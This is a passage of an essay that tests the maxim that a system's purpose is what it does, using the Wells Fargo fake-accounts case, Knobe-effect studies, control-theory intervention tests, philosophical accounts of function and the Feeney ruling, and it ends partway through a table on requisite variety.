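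The figures also changed with the sales goals. As goals became harder to meet, the share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Reports of misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Both trends reversed after the bank began to ease its goals, but the bank was also paying more attention to cheating by then, so the easier goals may not have been the only cause. The internal report of 2004 had better evidence from two other banks, which dismissed far fewer people for cheating after they changed their incentive programs.

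A critic who started from results would therefore have correctly suspected the sales goals years before the bank dropped them. But the critic would have had to look beyond the bonuses. In the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016), the agency's director, Richard Cordray, says employees acted "to hit sales targets and receive bonuses". The Wells Fargo directors found that dismissed employees seldom mentioned bonuses and usually blamed pressure from their managers. The directors concede that these accounts may have been partly self-serving, but the 2004 report had also identified fear of losing one's job as the incentive to cheat.

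#### What a literal reading gets wrong

Taken literally, the maxim implies that opening fake accounts was a purpose of Wells Fargo. A banker who was two sales short at the end of the day did aim to open fake accounts, but only to reach the sales target. The practice made little sense for the bank, because low-quality accounts cost it money. The suspicious deposit accounts and cards brought in about $2.4 million in fees, which the bank then had to refund, and it also had to pay $185 million in penalties.

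Outright fake accounts barely raised the bank's main measure of cross-selling, which is evidence against the suspicion that the bank wanted them in order to impress investors. When the directors' consultants removed every account that customers had never funded, the measure for the last quarter of 2013 fell only from 6.16 to 6.14. Also removing all the suspicious accounts and cards never lowered it by more than 0.04. The bank supplied the data, and the calculation did not test the effect of accounts that customers agreed to and funded but did not need, which may have done more for the bank's image.

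The leaders' emails suggest that they wanted sales growth. They called unwanted and unused products "slippage" and accepted them as part of doing business. Many witnesses said that Matthew Raphaelson, who set the goals, thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. He and Tolstedt worried that strict quality rules would also reduce sales of accounts that customers used. Fake accounts were a side effect of the sales drive. The leaders tolerated junk accounts and, the directors say, never properly faced the likelihood that customers had not agreed to some of them.

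The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Wells Fargo had wanted fake accounts, it should have resisted attempts to detect them. Instead, it paid for training, investigators and quality checks for more than a decade while protecting its sales goals. One witness said there was "no appetite to change the model". A regulator who took the maxim literally, and so believed the bank wanted fake accounts, might have ordered even more detection and left the sales goals alone.

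The leaders are still responsible for results they knew about, whether or not they wanted them. Tolstedt and her risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board, which learned the total only from the settlements of September 2016. This resembles one of Davies's accountability sinks because it kept bad news from people who could have acted on it, but here the directors could name who had blocked it. The directors thought the two probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms and were not trying to encourage cheating. The board dismissed five executives and took back or reduced more than $180 million in pay.

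### The claim that agencies preserve their problems

Critics also charge that public agencies and charities come to depend on the problem they exist to solve. Brad, another of Alexander's commenters, calls this Pournelle's Iron Law, after the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. For example, the staff of a government homelessness agency would lose their jobs if homelessness ended, so they have an interest in prolonging it or even making it worse. A commenter named hwold claims more cautiously that such incentives exist and will have at least some influence on results.

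Alexander responds by asking whether a city that abolished its fire department would have fewer fires because nobody would have an incentive to preserve them. He asks the same about crime without police and cancer deaths without doctors. He grants that Brad's claim is probably true in some cases, but thinks it is not nearly true enough to be an iron law. He says the doctors he knows who treat drug abuse mostly do their best in a tough situation, and that drug abuse continues because fentanyl is extremely addictive.

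His counterfactual refutes the idea that these agencies do more to cause their problems than to relieve them. It is less effective against hwold, because an agency can do much more good than harm and still hold back from doing more. Suppose a town would have 100 serious fires a year without a fire department and has 40 with one. Abolishing the department would be a mistake. But if regular inspections of old buildings would cut the number to 25, and the department does not carry them out, a critic can reasonably ask why.

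The department may have no inspectors, or landlords may be keeping inspectors out. If the town sets the department's budget by the number of fires it fights, hwold's explanation becomes more plausible. A comparison with a department that has different incentives would be useful, like the comparison Wells Fargo's investigators made with other banks in 2004. Alexander's point about the doctors' good character doesn't settle the matter either, since incentives can influence decent people. His point about fentanyl is stronger, because it explains why the problem would persist even if every doctor wanted to end it.

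Homelessness in San Francisco is a harder case. A commenter named TimG had seen reports that the city paid private groups billions to solve homelessness and that the problem got worse. He took the maxim to mean that the groups exist to collect the money. As Alexander understands it, some of these groups try to build shelters, while others defend homeless people against being forced into them. On this account, each group does roughly what it says, and their efforts cancel out. Alexander is drawing on general knowledge and cites no figures, so he offers a rival explanation but doesn't refute TimG's. To support TimG's version, a critic would need to find a group that turned down a workable way to house people because it would have lost funding.

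## Choosing the system and the outcome

TimG and Alexander disagreed about homelessness in San Francisco partly because they were looking at different systems. TimG treated the city's private groups as one system that takes in money and leaves people on the street, while Alexander treated each group as a separate system.

The maxim can't settle which of them chose better, because it leaves the observer to choose both the system and the outcome. To choose the system, the observer draws a system boundary, deciding which parts belong to the system and which to its surroundings. To choose the outcome, the observer picks from the many things the system does. New York's buses, for example, carry passengers, emit carbon dioxide and, as Alexander points out, crush ants.

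### Beer's spare parts and trains

Beer's examples in *The Heart of Enterprise* show that the purpose people impute to a system depends on these choices. He and the car company could have agreed on how many spare parts there were and how long they took to arrive, and still imputed different purposes to the arrangement, because Beer was looking at the wait and he guessed that the company was looking at its capital.

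In his railway example, Beer also changed the boundary of the system, from the whole network to a single train. He lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and had to catch a small diesel train that was noisy with tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the network's purpose was to discourage him from traveling by rail, and that the diesel train's was to prevent him from working or smoking on the way. A tourist on the same train might have said its purpose was to show people Wales.

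The railway's planners presumably didn't have Beer in mind, so his conclusions are false if "purpose" means what the planners wanted. They make sense only as descriptions of what the railway did to one passenger. This fits the lesson Beer drew, that the observer imputes the purpose.

Harish gives Beer a constructivist reading, which assumes that people construct the categories they use to describe the world. He defines a system as a collection of variables that observers select to make sense of things. In the Quality Digest version of his essay, he adds that a system's boundaries and parts vary with the observer, who also assigns its purpose. On this view, Beer and the company made different systems out of the same warehouses and garages, neither of them the real one, because Beer chose to count days of waiting and the company chose to count capital.

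Observers may have less freedom than this suggests. *Organizational Systems*, a book about Beer's viable system model, distinguishes systems from "holons", which are ideas of a whole that people use for thinking, whether or not they correspond to a closed network of interacting people. The staff who moved Beer's spare parts would probably form a real network, because they sent one another orders and deliveries. The things that spoiled Beer's week wouldn't count as one if they were connected only by annoying him. An observer could reasonably include or exclude the parts factory, but some boundaries are still better than others.

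### A housing bureau and a housing market

One of Alexander's commenters, NegatingSilence, claimed that his government had deliberately raised housing prices to benefit asset owners. He wrote that the government talked about making homes affordable, yet prices had gone up by 500%.

Alexander replied that in his own country many groups push housing prices up for different reasons. Residents want to keep their suburbs quiet, environmentalists protect open land, and activists block new buildings that might attract the rich. He doubts that homeowners' wish for higher prices matters most, because if it did, they would support upzoning, which allows denser building and usually makes their land more valuable, and they mostly don't.

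Alexander also objects to the commenter's choice of both outcome and system. Someone else could have picked a different result of the same government, such as protecting the environment, and called that the purpose. It is also unclear which system the commenter meant. Alexander imagines that the government has an Affordable Housing Bureau, and he bets that the bureau makes housing slightly more affordable than it would otherwise be, while other forces make housing much less affordable.

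Suppose the average monthly rent in a city rises from $1,000 to $1,500 in ten years, and would have reached $1,550 without the bureau.

| System | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that affects housing in the city | Average rent | The rent ten years ago | $500 higher |
| The housing bureau | Average rent | The rent this year if there were no bureau | $50 lower |

Both rows are true. One observer can therefore say that the purpose of the city's housing system is to raise rents, and another that the purpose of the bureau is to lower them. They would contradict each other only if they had chosen the same system, outcome and comparison. The comparison is easy to overlook. A critic who judges the bureau by comparing today's rent with the rent ten years ago also blames it for everything else that affected rents in that time.

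The central principle of Beer's model is that every viable system contains a viable system and is itself part of a larger one. A part can do the opposite of what the whole does and still support the same end. Many freezers contain a small heater that melts ice off the cooling coil, which helps the freezer stay cold because ice insulates the coil. In the housing example, though, the bureau works against the rest of the system. An observer who knows only what the whole does can't tell whether the bureau supports that result or works against it. Someone who shows that a city's policies raised rents, and then accuses the bureau's staff of wanting high rents, has switched from the whole system to one of its parts.

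Drawing a wide boundary can also give a system a purpose that nobody inside it holds. Alexander finds it odd to say that the purpose of the "system of two countries" in a nuclear arms race is to have the race. He also isn't sure that "system" is the right word, though it seems fair, since each country builds missiles in response to the other's. But each may want only to be safe, and an observer who studied the countries separately might conclude that this was the purpose of both. Researchers face the same choice with AI agents, whose goals they can measure one agent at a time or jointly.

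### Why harmful outcomes mislead observers

People with opposite politics can apply the maxim to the same institution and reach opposite conclusions. A commenter named Kay suggested that American criminal justice, which imprisons so many people and especially people of color, may be working as some of those involved want. Alexander compares this with a post he found on X, which claimed that the system lets criminals off lightly because its purpose is to get people raped and murdered. Each writer picked the outcome they hated most. Two examples can't show how common this is, but experiments have found that people judge harmful outcomes differently from helpful ones.

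*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) reports the best-known experiment. The philosopher Joshua Knobe gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In the story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. Knobe randomly assigned half the people a version with "help" in place of "harm".

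Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of the other group said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care whether this moves his soldiers into or out of the enemy's line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

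In both stories of each pair, the character has the same aim and is equally indifferent to the side effect. Readers learned this from his own words. An observer who follows the maxim ignores such statements and therefore has even less information than those readers for telling the aim from the side effect.

#### Replications

FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study, both successful. The larger effect it reports comes from the Many Labs 2 project of 2018, which found a standardized gap of 1.75 between the two groups, compared with 1.45 in the original.

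Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, presented the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. The gap between these figures was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, and about 11 points larger among managers than among people in other positions. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues tested many differences without correcting for the number of tests, so these two need confirmation.

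In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave 16 stories to 416 Iranian students, 26 for each story, and did not find the Knobe effect in any of them. Groups of 26 are small, but an effect as large as the German one would be hard to miss, because about 24 of the 26 students would call a harm intentional and only about two would call a help intentional. The failure is more likely due to the new stories or the students than to chance.

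#### Rival explanations

Knobe suggests that people judge whether an act is intentional partly by whether its result is bad, because they are more willing to blame than to praise.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed instead that people call the harm intentional because they don't want to seem to excuse the chairman. If so, people who can blame him in some other way should stop calling the harm intentional. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this prediction in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank four statements about the chairman. About 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame, while 21% preferred the statement that he deserved blame but had not acted intentionally. In another of their studies, 54 people rated whether he was to blame and then whether he had acted intentionally.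 Nobody agreed that he was to blame but denied that he had acted intentionally. The samples were small, but the results count against Adams and Steadman's proposal.

"Intentionally" may also have two meanings. In the narrow sense, the chairman must have wanted the harm or chosen it as a means to profit. In the wide sense, he need only have known about the harm and been to blame for it. When Sytsma and colleagues showed 50 people all four statements together, half agreed both that he had harmed the environment intentionally and that he had not. Two meanings would explain this, though Sytsma and colleagues present the idea as speculation.

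*Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, however, reports studies suggesting that blameworthiness doesn't affect judgments of intention. People may instead infer something about the chairman's attitudes that the story leaves out, since a man who doesn't care about causing damage may seem to have a worse attitude than one who doesn't care about bringing a benefit. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues say the debate about the causes is far from settled, and philosophers also disagree about whether these judgments are mistaken.

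Knobe's experiment suggests how a critic who has chosen a harmful outcome could go wrong. The critic decides that an institution harmed people intentionally, which may be true in the wide sense, and then concludes that the harm was its purpose, which requires the narrow sense. Blame requires only the wide sense, so someone can hold the institution responsible without drawing that conclusion. The experiment doesn't show that people look for harmful outcomes, because Knobe chose the outcome for them, and he asked about intention rather than purpose.

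A critic can check for this by imagining that the effect was beneficial. If exhaust from New York's buses helped the city's trees, few people would say the city ran buses to feed the trees. Someone who calls pollution a purpose of the buses, but wouldn't say the same of healthy trees, needs a reason other than disliking pollution.

#### From a chairman to an institution

The maxim is usually about organizations, but Knobe's stories are about individuals. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, replaced the chairman with a board and later with an invented corporation, ACME Inc. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 8, and in the table, answers of 5 or more count as "intentional".

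| Study | Who acts | Participants | Called the harm intentional | Called the help intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe | A chairman | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Schmidt-Petri and colleagues | A chairman | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% |
| Michael and Szigeti | A board | 65 | 96.8% | 20.6% |
| Michael and Szigeti | A board whose members all opposed the plan | 102 | 75.9% | 22.9% |
| Michael and Szigeti | A corporation | 206 | 87.2% | 43.8% |

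The most relevant case is the board whose members all tried to prevent the program but were overridden by the interests of the company and its shareholders. Three-quarters of the participants who read about harm still said the board had caused it intentionally. Many people will evidently assign an intention to a group even when they know its members wanted something else.

In another experiment, with 411 people, Michael and Szigeti named the three board members and asked about them separately from the board. Participants gave the members less blame or praise when the members had opposed the program (an average of 5.22) than when they had supported it (5.92). The board's average was almost the same in both cases (6.22 and 6.19). Other researchers have since replicated two of the group experiments but found laypeople more divided about whether groups are agents in their own right.

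The results about individuals therefore apply fairly well to organizations that can make a decision. They may apply less well to a housing market, which has no board to approve a program. Even for ACME, the gap between harm and help was smaller than in Knobe's first experiment, at about 43 points compared with 59, because more people said the corporation had helped intentionally.

Talking about what a group wants may also distract observers from its members. *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* reports that the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to its members. A critic who says that Wells Fargo wanted fake accounts could easily overlook what Tolstedt wanted, even though her emails were some of the best evidence about the bank's aims.

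### Whether observer-dependence makes the maxim empty

A skeptic may object that observers who choose the system, the outcome and the comparison can reach any conclusion they like. Beer could have said that the railway's purpose was to entertain tourists, burn diesel or annoy smokers.

But many useful facts depend on a choice of this kind. A passenger seated on a train is motionless relative to the carriage and moving at sixty miles an hour relative to the track. Anyone measuring the passenger's speed has to choose a reference point, but after that, the speed is not up to them. Similarly, once a critic names the housing bureau as the system, average rent as the outcome and the same city without the bureau as the comparison, other people can look for evidence that the critic is wrong.

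It also helps to choose the outcome before looking at the results. Suppose an agency has no effect on any of the twenty outcomes an observer checks, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to get worse by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one seems to get worse is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An observer who reports only that outcome will seem to have shown that the agency does harm. With one outcome named in advance, the chance of this false alarm would have been 5%.

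Stating which system and outcome were chosen makes a claim about effects testable, but a claim about purpose may need more. Beer could report from his own experience that the railway discouraged him from traveling. If calling this the railway's purpose means only that Beer chose to discuss this effect, the maxim is true by definition and the word "purpose" adds no information. If it means that the railway aimed to keep him away, the claim could easily be false, and no choice of boundary would make it true.

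The skeptic is therefore right about the identity reading, under which any effect an observer selects counts as a purpose. The advice to start with outcomes is still useful, because different observers notice different ones. If a customer describes "a system for not supplying spare parts", the parts manager can disagree that this is the company's aim and still realize that nobody has been tracking how long customers wait.

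## Telling an aim from a side effect

New York's buses carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide, four billion pounds of it by Alexander's figure. He calls the emissions an unintended side effect, and few people would disagree. But it is harder to say how an observer could tell which one is the aim, because the buses do both every day.

Alexander imagines a government department that exists to emit as much carbon dioxide as possible. People sometimes ride motorcycles along its vast network of gas pipes to get around. This traffic is minor in his example, but it could grow until the department carried as many people and emitted as much carbon dioxide as the buses. The two systems would then have the same outputs, although one is aimed at transport and the other at emissions. Alexander uses the example to show that people need the word "purpose", but he doesn't explain how an observer who had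 only a list of outputs could tell which system was which.

### Blocking an outcome

An observer can use an intervention test to tell an aim from a side effect. The observer blocks or shifts one outcome and watches whether the system acts to restore it.

A heating system regularly produces both warmth and exhaust gas. Suppose it is holding a room at 20 degrees. An observer opens a window and calculates that the temperature would settle at 14 degrees if the boiler kept burning fuel at the same rate. Instead, the boiler burns more fuel and the room returns almost to 20. The observer then closes the window and fits a filter that captures all the gas leaving the flue. The boiler doesn't burn more fuel to get more gas into the air, and nobody removes the filter. The exhaust is a side effect because the system doesn't compensate for its loss, as it does for the loss of warmth.

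A good intervention changes the outcome in question and as little else as possible. The filter must not slow the gas down, because a blocked flue would put out the flame and cool the room, and someone would then clear the flue to warm the room again.

The same method would separate the two New York systems even if their outputs matched to the pound.

| Intervention | Likely response of the bus agency | Likely response of the carbon dioxide department |
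|---|---|---|
| Someone captures the gas at no cost to the system | It runs the buses as before. | It pumps out more gas or removes the equipment. |
| A flood cuts off a route that people use to cross the city | It sends the buses another way. | It does nothing, as long as the gas still flows. |
| Someone offers a free replacement that carries as many people and emits nothing | It accepts. | It refuses. |

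Few people could flood a road to test a real agency, but an observer can study how the agency responds to floods, strikes and fuel shortages when they happen.

One of Alexander's commenters, Jared Peterson, came close to proposing this test. He suggested that one can coherently call changing the climate a purpose of modern capitalism, because the system seems to work toward that result and adapt when people push against it. Alexander agreed that such talk makes sense for an undesigned system with no humans in it, but that description doesn't fit capitalism. Peterson's evidence is also weak because most pushes against climate change push against something else too. If a government taxes coal and a power company switches to gas, the company may be defending its supply of cheap energy. To find out whether the company aims at a warmer climate, an observer would have to remove the warming and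 leave the cheap energy, perhaps by capturing the company's carbon dioxide for free. The company probably wouldn't burn extra fuel to restore the lost warming.

### How strongly a system defends an outcome

In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), William Powers made the test quantitative. He wanted psychologists to adopt control theory, the mathematics engineers use to analyze feedback. He treated an organism as connecting an input quantity that it senses to an output quantity that it produces. The input depends partly on the organism's output and partly on outside disturbances.

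The important number is the loop gain, *G*. If the input changes by one unit, the organism changes its output, and this in turn changes the input by *G* units. Once everything has settled,

remaining shift = (shift the disturbance would cause alone) ÷ (1 − *G*)

With negative feedback, *G* is less than zero. For the people in Powers's experiments, it was typically −30 or stronger, which leaves at most 1/31 of a disturbance, or about 3%. A heating system with a *G* of −30 would let the open window cool the room by about 0.2 degrees instead of 6. If *G* were −1, the room would lose 3 degrees, a weak defense of the temperature. If *G* is zero, the whole shift remains, as it does when the filter captures the exhaust. The formula therefore allows for degrees of defense.

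One of the experiments resembles the problem of the buses. The subject watched four bars of light on a screen, each drifting up and down under its own random disturbance. The subject also held a handle that moved all four bars by equal amounts, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked the subject to choose one bar and hold it steady. A list of the handle's effects would have included all four bars without showing which one the subject had chosen.

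To identify the chosen bar, Powers calculated how much each bar should vary if the handle's movements were unrelated to the disturbances, and compared this with how much each bar did vary. The chosen bar varied far less than expected. In ten-minute runs, the other three varied about as much as expected.

He also required a check that the subject could sense the outcome. When he covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, while covering the others made no difference. Likewise, if nobody at the agency knows how much carbon dioxide the buses emit, and no instrument measures it, the agency can't be controlling the amount. An agency that does measure its emissions may be trying to raise them, lower them or just report them, so the observer still has to interfere to find out which.

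In these experiments, inferring the subject's purpose from visible effects can be misleading. The handle's position had a correlation of up to 0.8 with the bars the subject was ignoring, but usually less than 0.1 with the bar the subject was controlling, because that bar hardly moved. Similarly, a good heating system burns more fuel and emits more exhaust gas on cold days, while the room stays at 20 degrees. An observer who looked for whatever varies with the boiler's activity would notice the exhaust gas and overlook the temperature.

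### Means and ends

Systems also restore the means they use to pursue their aims. If a diesel delivery fails to arrive, a bus agency will buy diesel elsewhere, and its emissions will soon return to their old level. An observer who watched only the exhaust might conclude that the agency had acted to restore the emissions.

The observer can tell a means from an end by providing the end in another way and seeing whether the system drops the means. If the agency gets electric buses that run as far and cost as little, it no longer has a reason to buy diesel. The carbon dioxide department might also own diesel buses to produce the gas, but leaving them idling in the depot would work just as well.

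Carrying passengers may be a means too. If a new subway line took the same people to the same places faster, a city that cared only about their journeys could close the bus route. The bus agency might fight the closure to protect its budget or its drivers' jobs. The city and the agency are different systems, so an observer could find that the city uses the route to make travel easier, while the agency uses it to protect its budget or jobs.

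### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Beer's 1989 paper describes a related idea, "directive correlation", which Gerd Sommerhoff published in 1950. In it, a common cause, which Sommerhoff called a coenetic variable (from the Greek for "common"), affects both the surroundings and the system's response, and the two effects converge on a later outcome.

Suppose a bus breaks down with forty people on board. The breakdown strands them at the roadside, and it also makes the driver call the depot, which sends a spare bus to pick them up. If the bus had broken down two miles farther on, the spare bus would have gone there instead. The breakdown also changes how much exhaust the buses emit that morning, but the agency doesn't adjust its response to that change.

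Directive correlation covers some systems that the open-window test would miss. Some heating systems use a thermometer outside the house. When the weather turns cold, the cold draws heat out of the room but also makes the boiler burn harder, so the room stays warm. If someone opens a window, the outdoor reading stays the same and the boiler doesn't adjust. The system is aimed at keeping the room warm, but it can correct only for the kind of disturbance it senses. An observer should therefore try more than one kind of disturbance before calling an outcome a side effect.

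Beer adds that when people don't recognize the common cause, the system seems better regulated than they have reason to expect. A passenger who doesn't know about the driver's call may think a spare bus came by luck.

### When the test misleads

A system may lack the power to restore an outcome it aims at. On a freezing night with the window open, a small boiler may run constantly while the room stays at 15 degrees. The observer should look at what the system does as well as the result, since the constant running is evidence of an aim that the boiler can't reach.

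Sometimes a system has an aim but makes no visible effort to reach it. A heating system set to 20 degrees does nothing when the sun heats the room to 28, because it cannot cool. Beer explains such cases by Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. If it always does the same thing, the outcome varies as much as the disturbances do, and with two possible responses it can at best halve the number of different outcomes. Beer thought that police procedures had too little variety to suppress crime, and that tax law had too little to prevent evasion.

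A slow response is also easy to miss. If an agency revises its bus timetable twice a year, an observer who watches for a week after a road closes will see stranded passengers and no reaction. Brief tests can also suggest an aim where there is none. In Powers's shorter runs, a bar that the subject was ignoring could seem steadier than expected just by chance. An observer needs to know roughly how often a system makes decisions and to watch for several rounds of them.

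A marble in a bowl presents the opposite difficulty, because it restores an outcome without having an aim. If someone pushes it up the side and lets go, it rolls back to the bottom. But the push supplied the energy for the return, whereas a boiler burns its own fuel. If a finger keeps pressing the marble, it stays off center, while a heating system warms the room again with the window still open. A very steep bowl would hold the marble almost still against the finger, so the most reliable check may be to cover the sensor, as with Powers's cardboard strip, because the marble has none.

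An aim is harder to rule out when the parts of a system are people. Suppose a city widens a congested road and the congestion comes back within a year. The drivers who returned have eyes and use fuel, so the checks that exclude the marble don't exclude them. But they wanted a quick trip, not a traffic jam, and they would leave the road empty if the city gave them a faster train. Economists who force a pricing program to cut its price, and then see the price climb back, likewise have to ask whether the higher price is the program's aim or a side effect of pursuing something else.

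### Taylor's objection and the pursuing car

A 1943 essay by Rosenblueth and colleagues tied purpose to negative feedback, and by 1950 philosophers were arguing about it. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticized its argument, starting with its definitions. He pointed out that under the essay's definition of "behavior", a still object behaves whenever the things around it move, as a parked bus would each time a taxi drove past.

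The intervention test can handle the parked bus, because the bus does nothing if someone reroutes the taxi. Taylor's more serious doubt was whether anyone can identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly assuming human purposes.

In their published reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that their critic seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the essay, if not all of it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes an example from the reply in which a car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being or a mechanism with its own sense organs steers the car.

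It makes no difference to the intervention test. If the man crosses the road and the car swerves after him, the car is pursuing him in either case. But using the word "clear" assumes an answer to Taylor's doubt. A car that swerves after a man may be trying to hit him, to stay two meters behind him or to keep him in its headlights, and these aims would produce much the same driving until he stopped. Powers met the same problem on his screen of four bars. A subject could keep two bars level or three in a straight line instead of holding one steady. Powers counted 16 such patterns that a subject could control with the handle, one at a time.

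Further interventions can separate the candidate aims. If the man stands still, a car that is only following him will brake. The observer can settle a lot this way, but only after thinking of the right candidates, which people usually do by asking what a person in the car would want. Taylor's doubt therefore fairly describes how observers arrive at their guesses, but it is less damaging to the tests that follow, because they can show that a guess is wrong.

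In a rejoinder in the same issue, he explained purposeful behavior by an agent's desires and beliefs, including beliefs the agent has never put into words, like someone's belief that their chair will hold them. On this account, the mechanical car has no purpose unless it has beliefs and desires, and the purpose of running the man down belongs to whoever built or sent it. The intervention test can show that the car is directed at the man but not whether it wants anything, and the police would still have to look for the person who sent it.

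### Why the buses are there

An observer who can't interfere with a system can ask instead why it has the parts it has. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. This explanation doesn't require a designer. Ayala had already argued in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (1970) that natural selection, a mechanistic process, accounts for the end-directed structures of living things, and that biologists need explanations that refer to ends.

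Wright set two conditions. The effect has to result from the thing's being there, and the thing has to be there because it has that effect. Carrying passengers meets both conditions for New York's buses. Their emissions meet only the first, because the city would have bought the buses even if they emitted nothing. For the imaginary department, emissions meet both conditions, because it laid its pipes in order to emit carbon dioxide. Transport meets only the first, because the motorcyclists came later.

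Another philosopher, Christopher Boorse, soon found a counterexample. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who would have repaired it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, so Wright's conditions make this its function, which seems wrong. The intervention test avoids this result, because the leak doesn't grow to compensate if a draft carries the gas away.

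Some arrangements in organizations survive in the same way as the leak. If an office's complaint form is too confusing for anyone to complete, complaints about the form never reach the office. The form lasts because it stops complaints, even if its author was only careless. Ten years of stopped complaints would be a good explanation of why the form was still there, but not yet a reason to think that anyone intended the form to stop complaints.

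Wright's account is more useful for objects that can't react. A speed bump is there because it slows cars. When drivers learn to steer around it, the bump doesn't react, so a test of the bump alone would miss its function. The council may respond by building a wider one, but an observer will see that only if they include the council in the system.

Robert Cummins rejected Wright's assumption that a thing's function explains why it is there. In a 1975 paper, he defined a function as a contribution to whichever capacity of a larger system the observer wants to explain. If that capacity is moving people around New York, then engines, drivers and timetables have functions, but carbon dioxide in the air does not. (Pushing spent gas out of the cylinders does, because the engines would stall otherwise.) But if a climate scientist wants to explain how the city warms the atmosphere, the emissions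 have a function because they contribute to that capacity.

Cummins thought such an analysis interesting only when the capacity is much more sophisticated than the parts that explain it, and adding up a city's emissions barely qualifies. Even so, his account, like Beer's, leaves a great deal to the observer. The observer may choose to explain either capacity in either system, so the account gives no way to distinguish the bus agency from the carbon dioxide department. It is good for explaining how an outcome comes about, which an engineer who wants cleaner buses needs to know.

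### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Courts need to separate aims from side effects when a law helps one group and harms another. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that ranked qualified veterans above nonveterans for civil-service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a nonveteran, scored well on the examinations but ranked below male veterans with lower scores. She argued that the law discriminated against women, and that the legislature must have intended a result so easy to foresee.

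The Court sided with the state, holding that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The legislature must have chosen the law at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. The same distinction separates New York, which runs its buses in spite of the exhaust, from the imaginary department, which runs its pipes because of it. The Court meant intention in the narrow sense, in which the chairman in Knobe's story did not harm the environment intentionally.

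In a footnote, the Court accepted that when harm is as inevitable as it was in this case, one can reasonably infer that the legislators wanted it, but it called such an inference a working tool and "not a synonym for proof". It decided that the inference failed here, partly because the law also disadvantaged a great many men who were not veterans.

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing among other things that the state could have rewarded veterans in ways that did much less harm to women. This is close to the test for means and ends, because a legislature that only wanted to help veterans should have been willing to use a less harmful method. But the milder methods, such as adding a few points to a veteran's score, would also have helped veterans less. A legislature might have rejected them because it valued veterans highly, so the refusal is weaker evidence of its aim than if the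 alternative had helped veterans just as much.

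## Telling an aim from a failure

A system may keep missing its aim because the task is hard, an opponent gets in the way, or part of the system is broken. For example, a cancer hospital may cure two-thirds of its patients and fail to cure the rest, year after year. Yet Beer's sentence about consistent failure implies there is no point in saying the hospital aims to cure them all.

### Hard tasks

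One of Alexander's commenters, Joost de Wit, defended the maxim by arguing that the hospital is "precisely designed to cure 66% of people" because it has limited money, doctors and approved drugs. He wrote that a system designed to cure 99% would look completely different.

Alexander replies that a hospital aiming to cure 66% of its patients would behave differently. If the actual hospital were on course to cure 70% next year and someone suggested getting back to 66% by making Dr. Smith relapse into alcoholism, the hospital would fire that person. If someone instead suggested a cheap and easy way to raise the rate, Alexander expects the hospital would eventually adopt it. A system aimed at 66% would correct a rise as well as a fall, but this hospital resists only a fall.

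De Wit is right that the same money, doctors and drugs will probably produce about the same cure rate next year, and that anyone who wants 99% has to change them. But the word "designed" turns this claim about what causes the rate into a claim about what the hospital is trying to do.

Some of these constraints are other people's choices. Alexander has sat in on hospital administration meetings, and he is sure that administrators have already considered getting more money. Insurers won't pay more and donors won't give more. For the whole health system, Congress and the president set the budget and weigh it against other priorities. Alexander imagines an America that spends so much on cancer hospitals that its bridges collapse. Congress presumably knows that a bigger budget would save some patients, so it should answer for the budget it chose, but it did not choose that budget in order to let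 patients die.

Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed a test similar to offering New York buses that emit nothing. She would ask whether a system would happily switch to producing its good effects without the bad ones. Alexander finds the test interesting but worries about who would make the switch. If a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, the board, junior staff and donors might all agree to the change while the chief executive refused. It would then be unclear whether the charity as a whole would switch, though an observer could still report who would accept and who would refuse.

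### Too few responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety explains more exactly how a system can try and still fail. "Variety" is the number of different states a thing can be in. Beer quotes Ashby as saying that "only variety in R's moves can force down the variety in the outcomes", where R is the regulator.

Suppose a police force faces three kinds of crime, each of which needs a different response.

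| Disturbance | Foot patrols | Tracing payments | Guarding warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street robbery | Stops | Continues | Continues |
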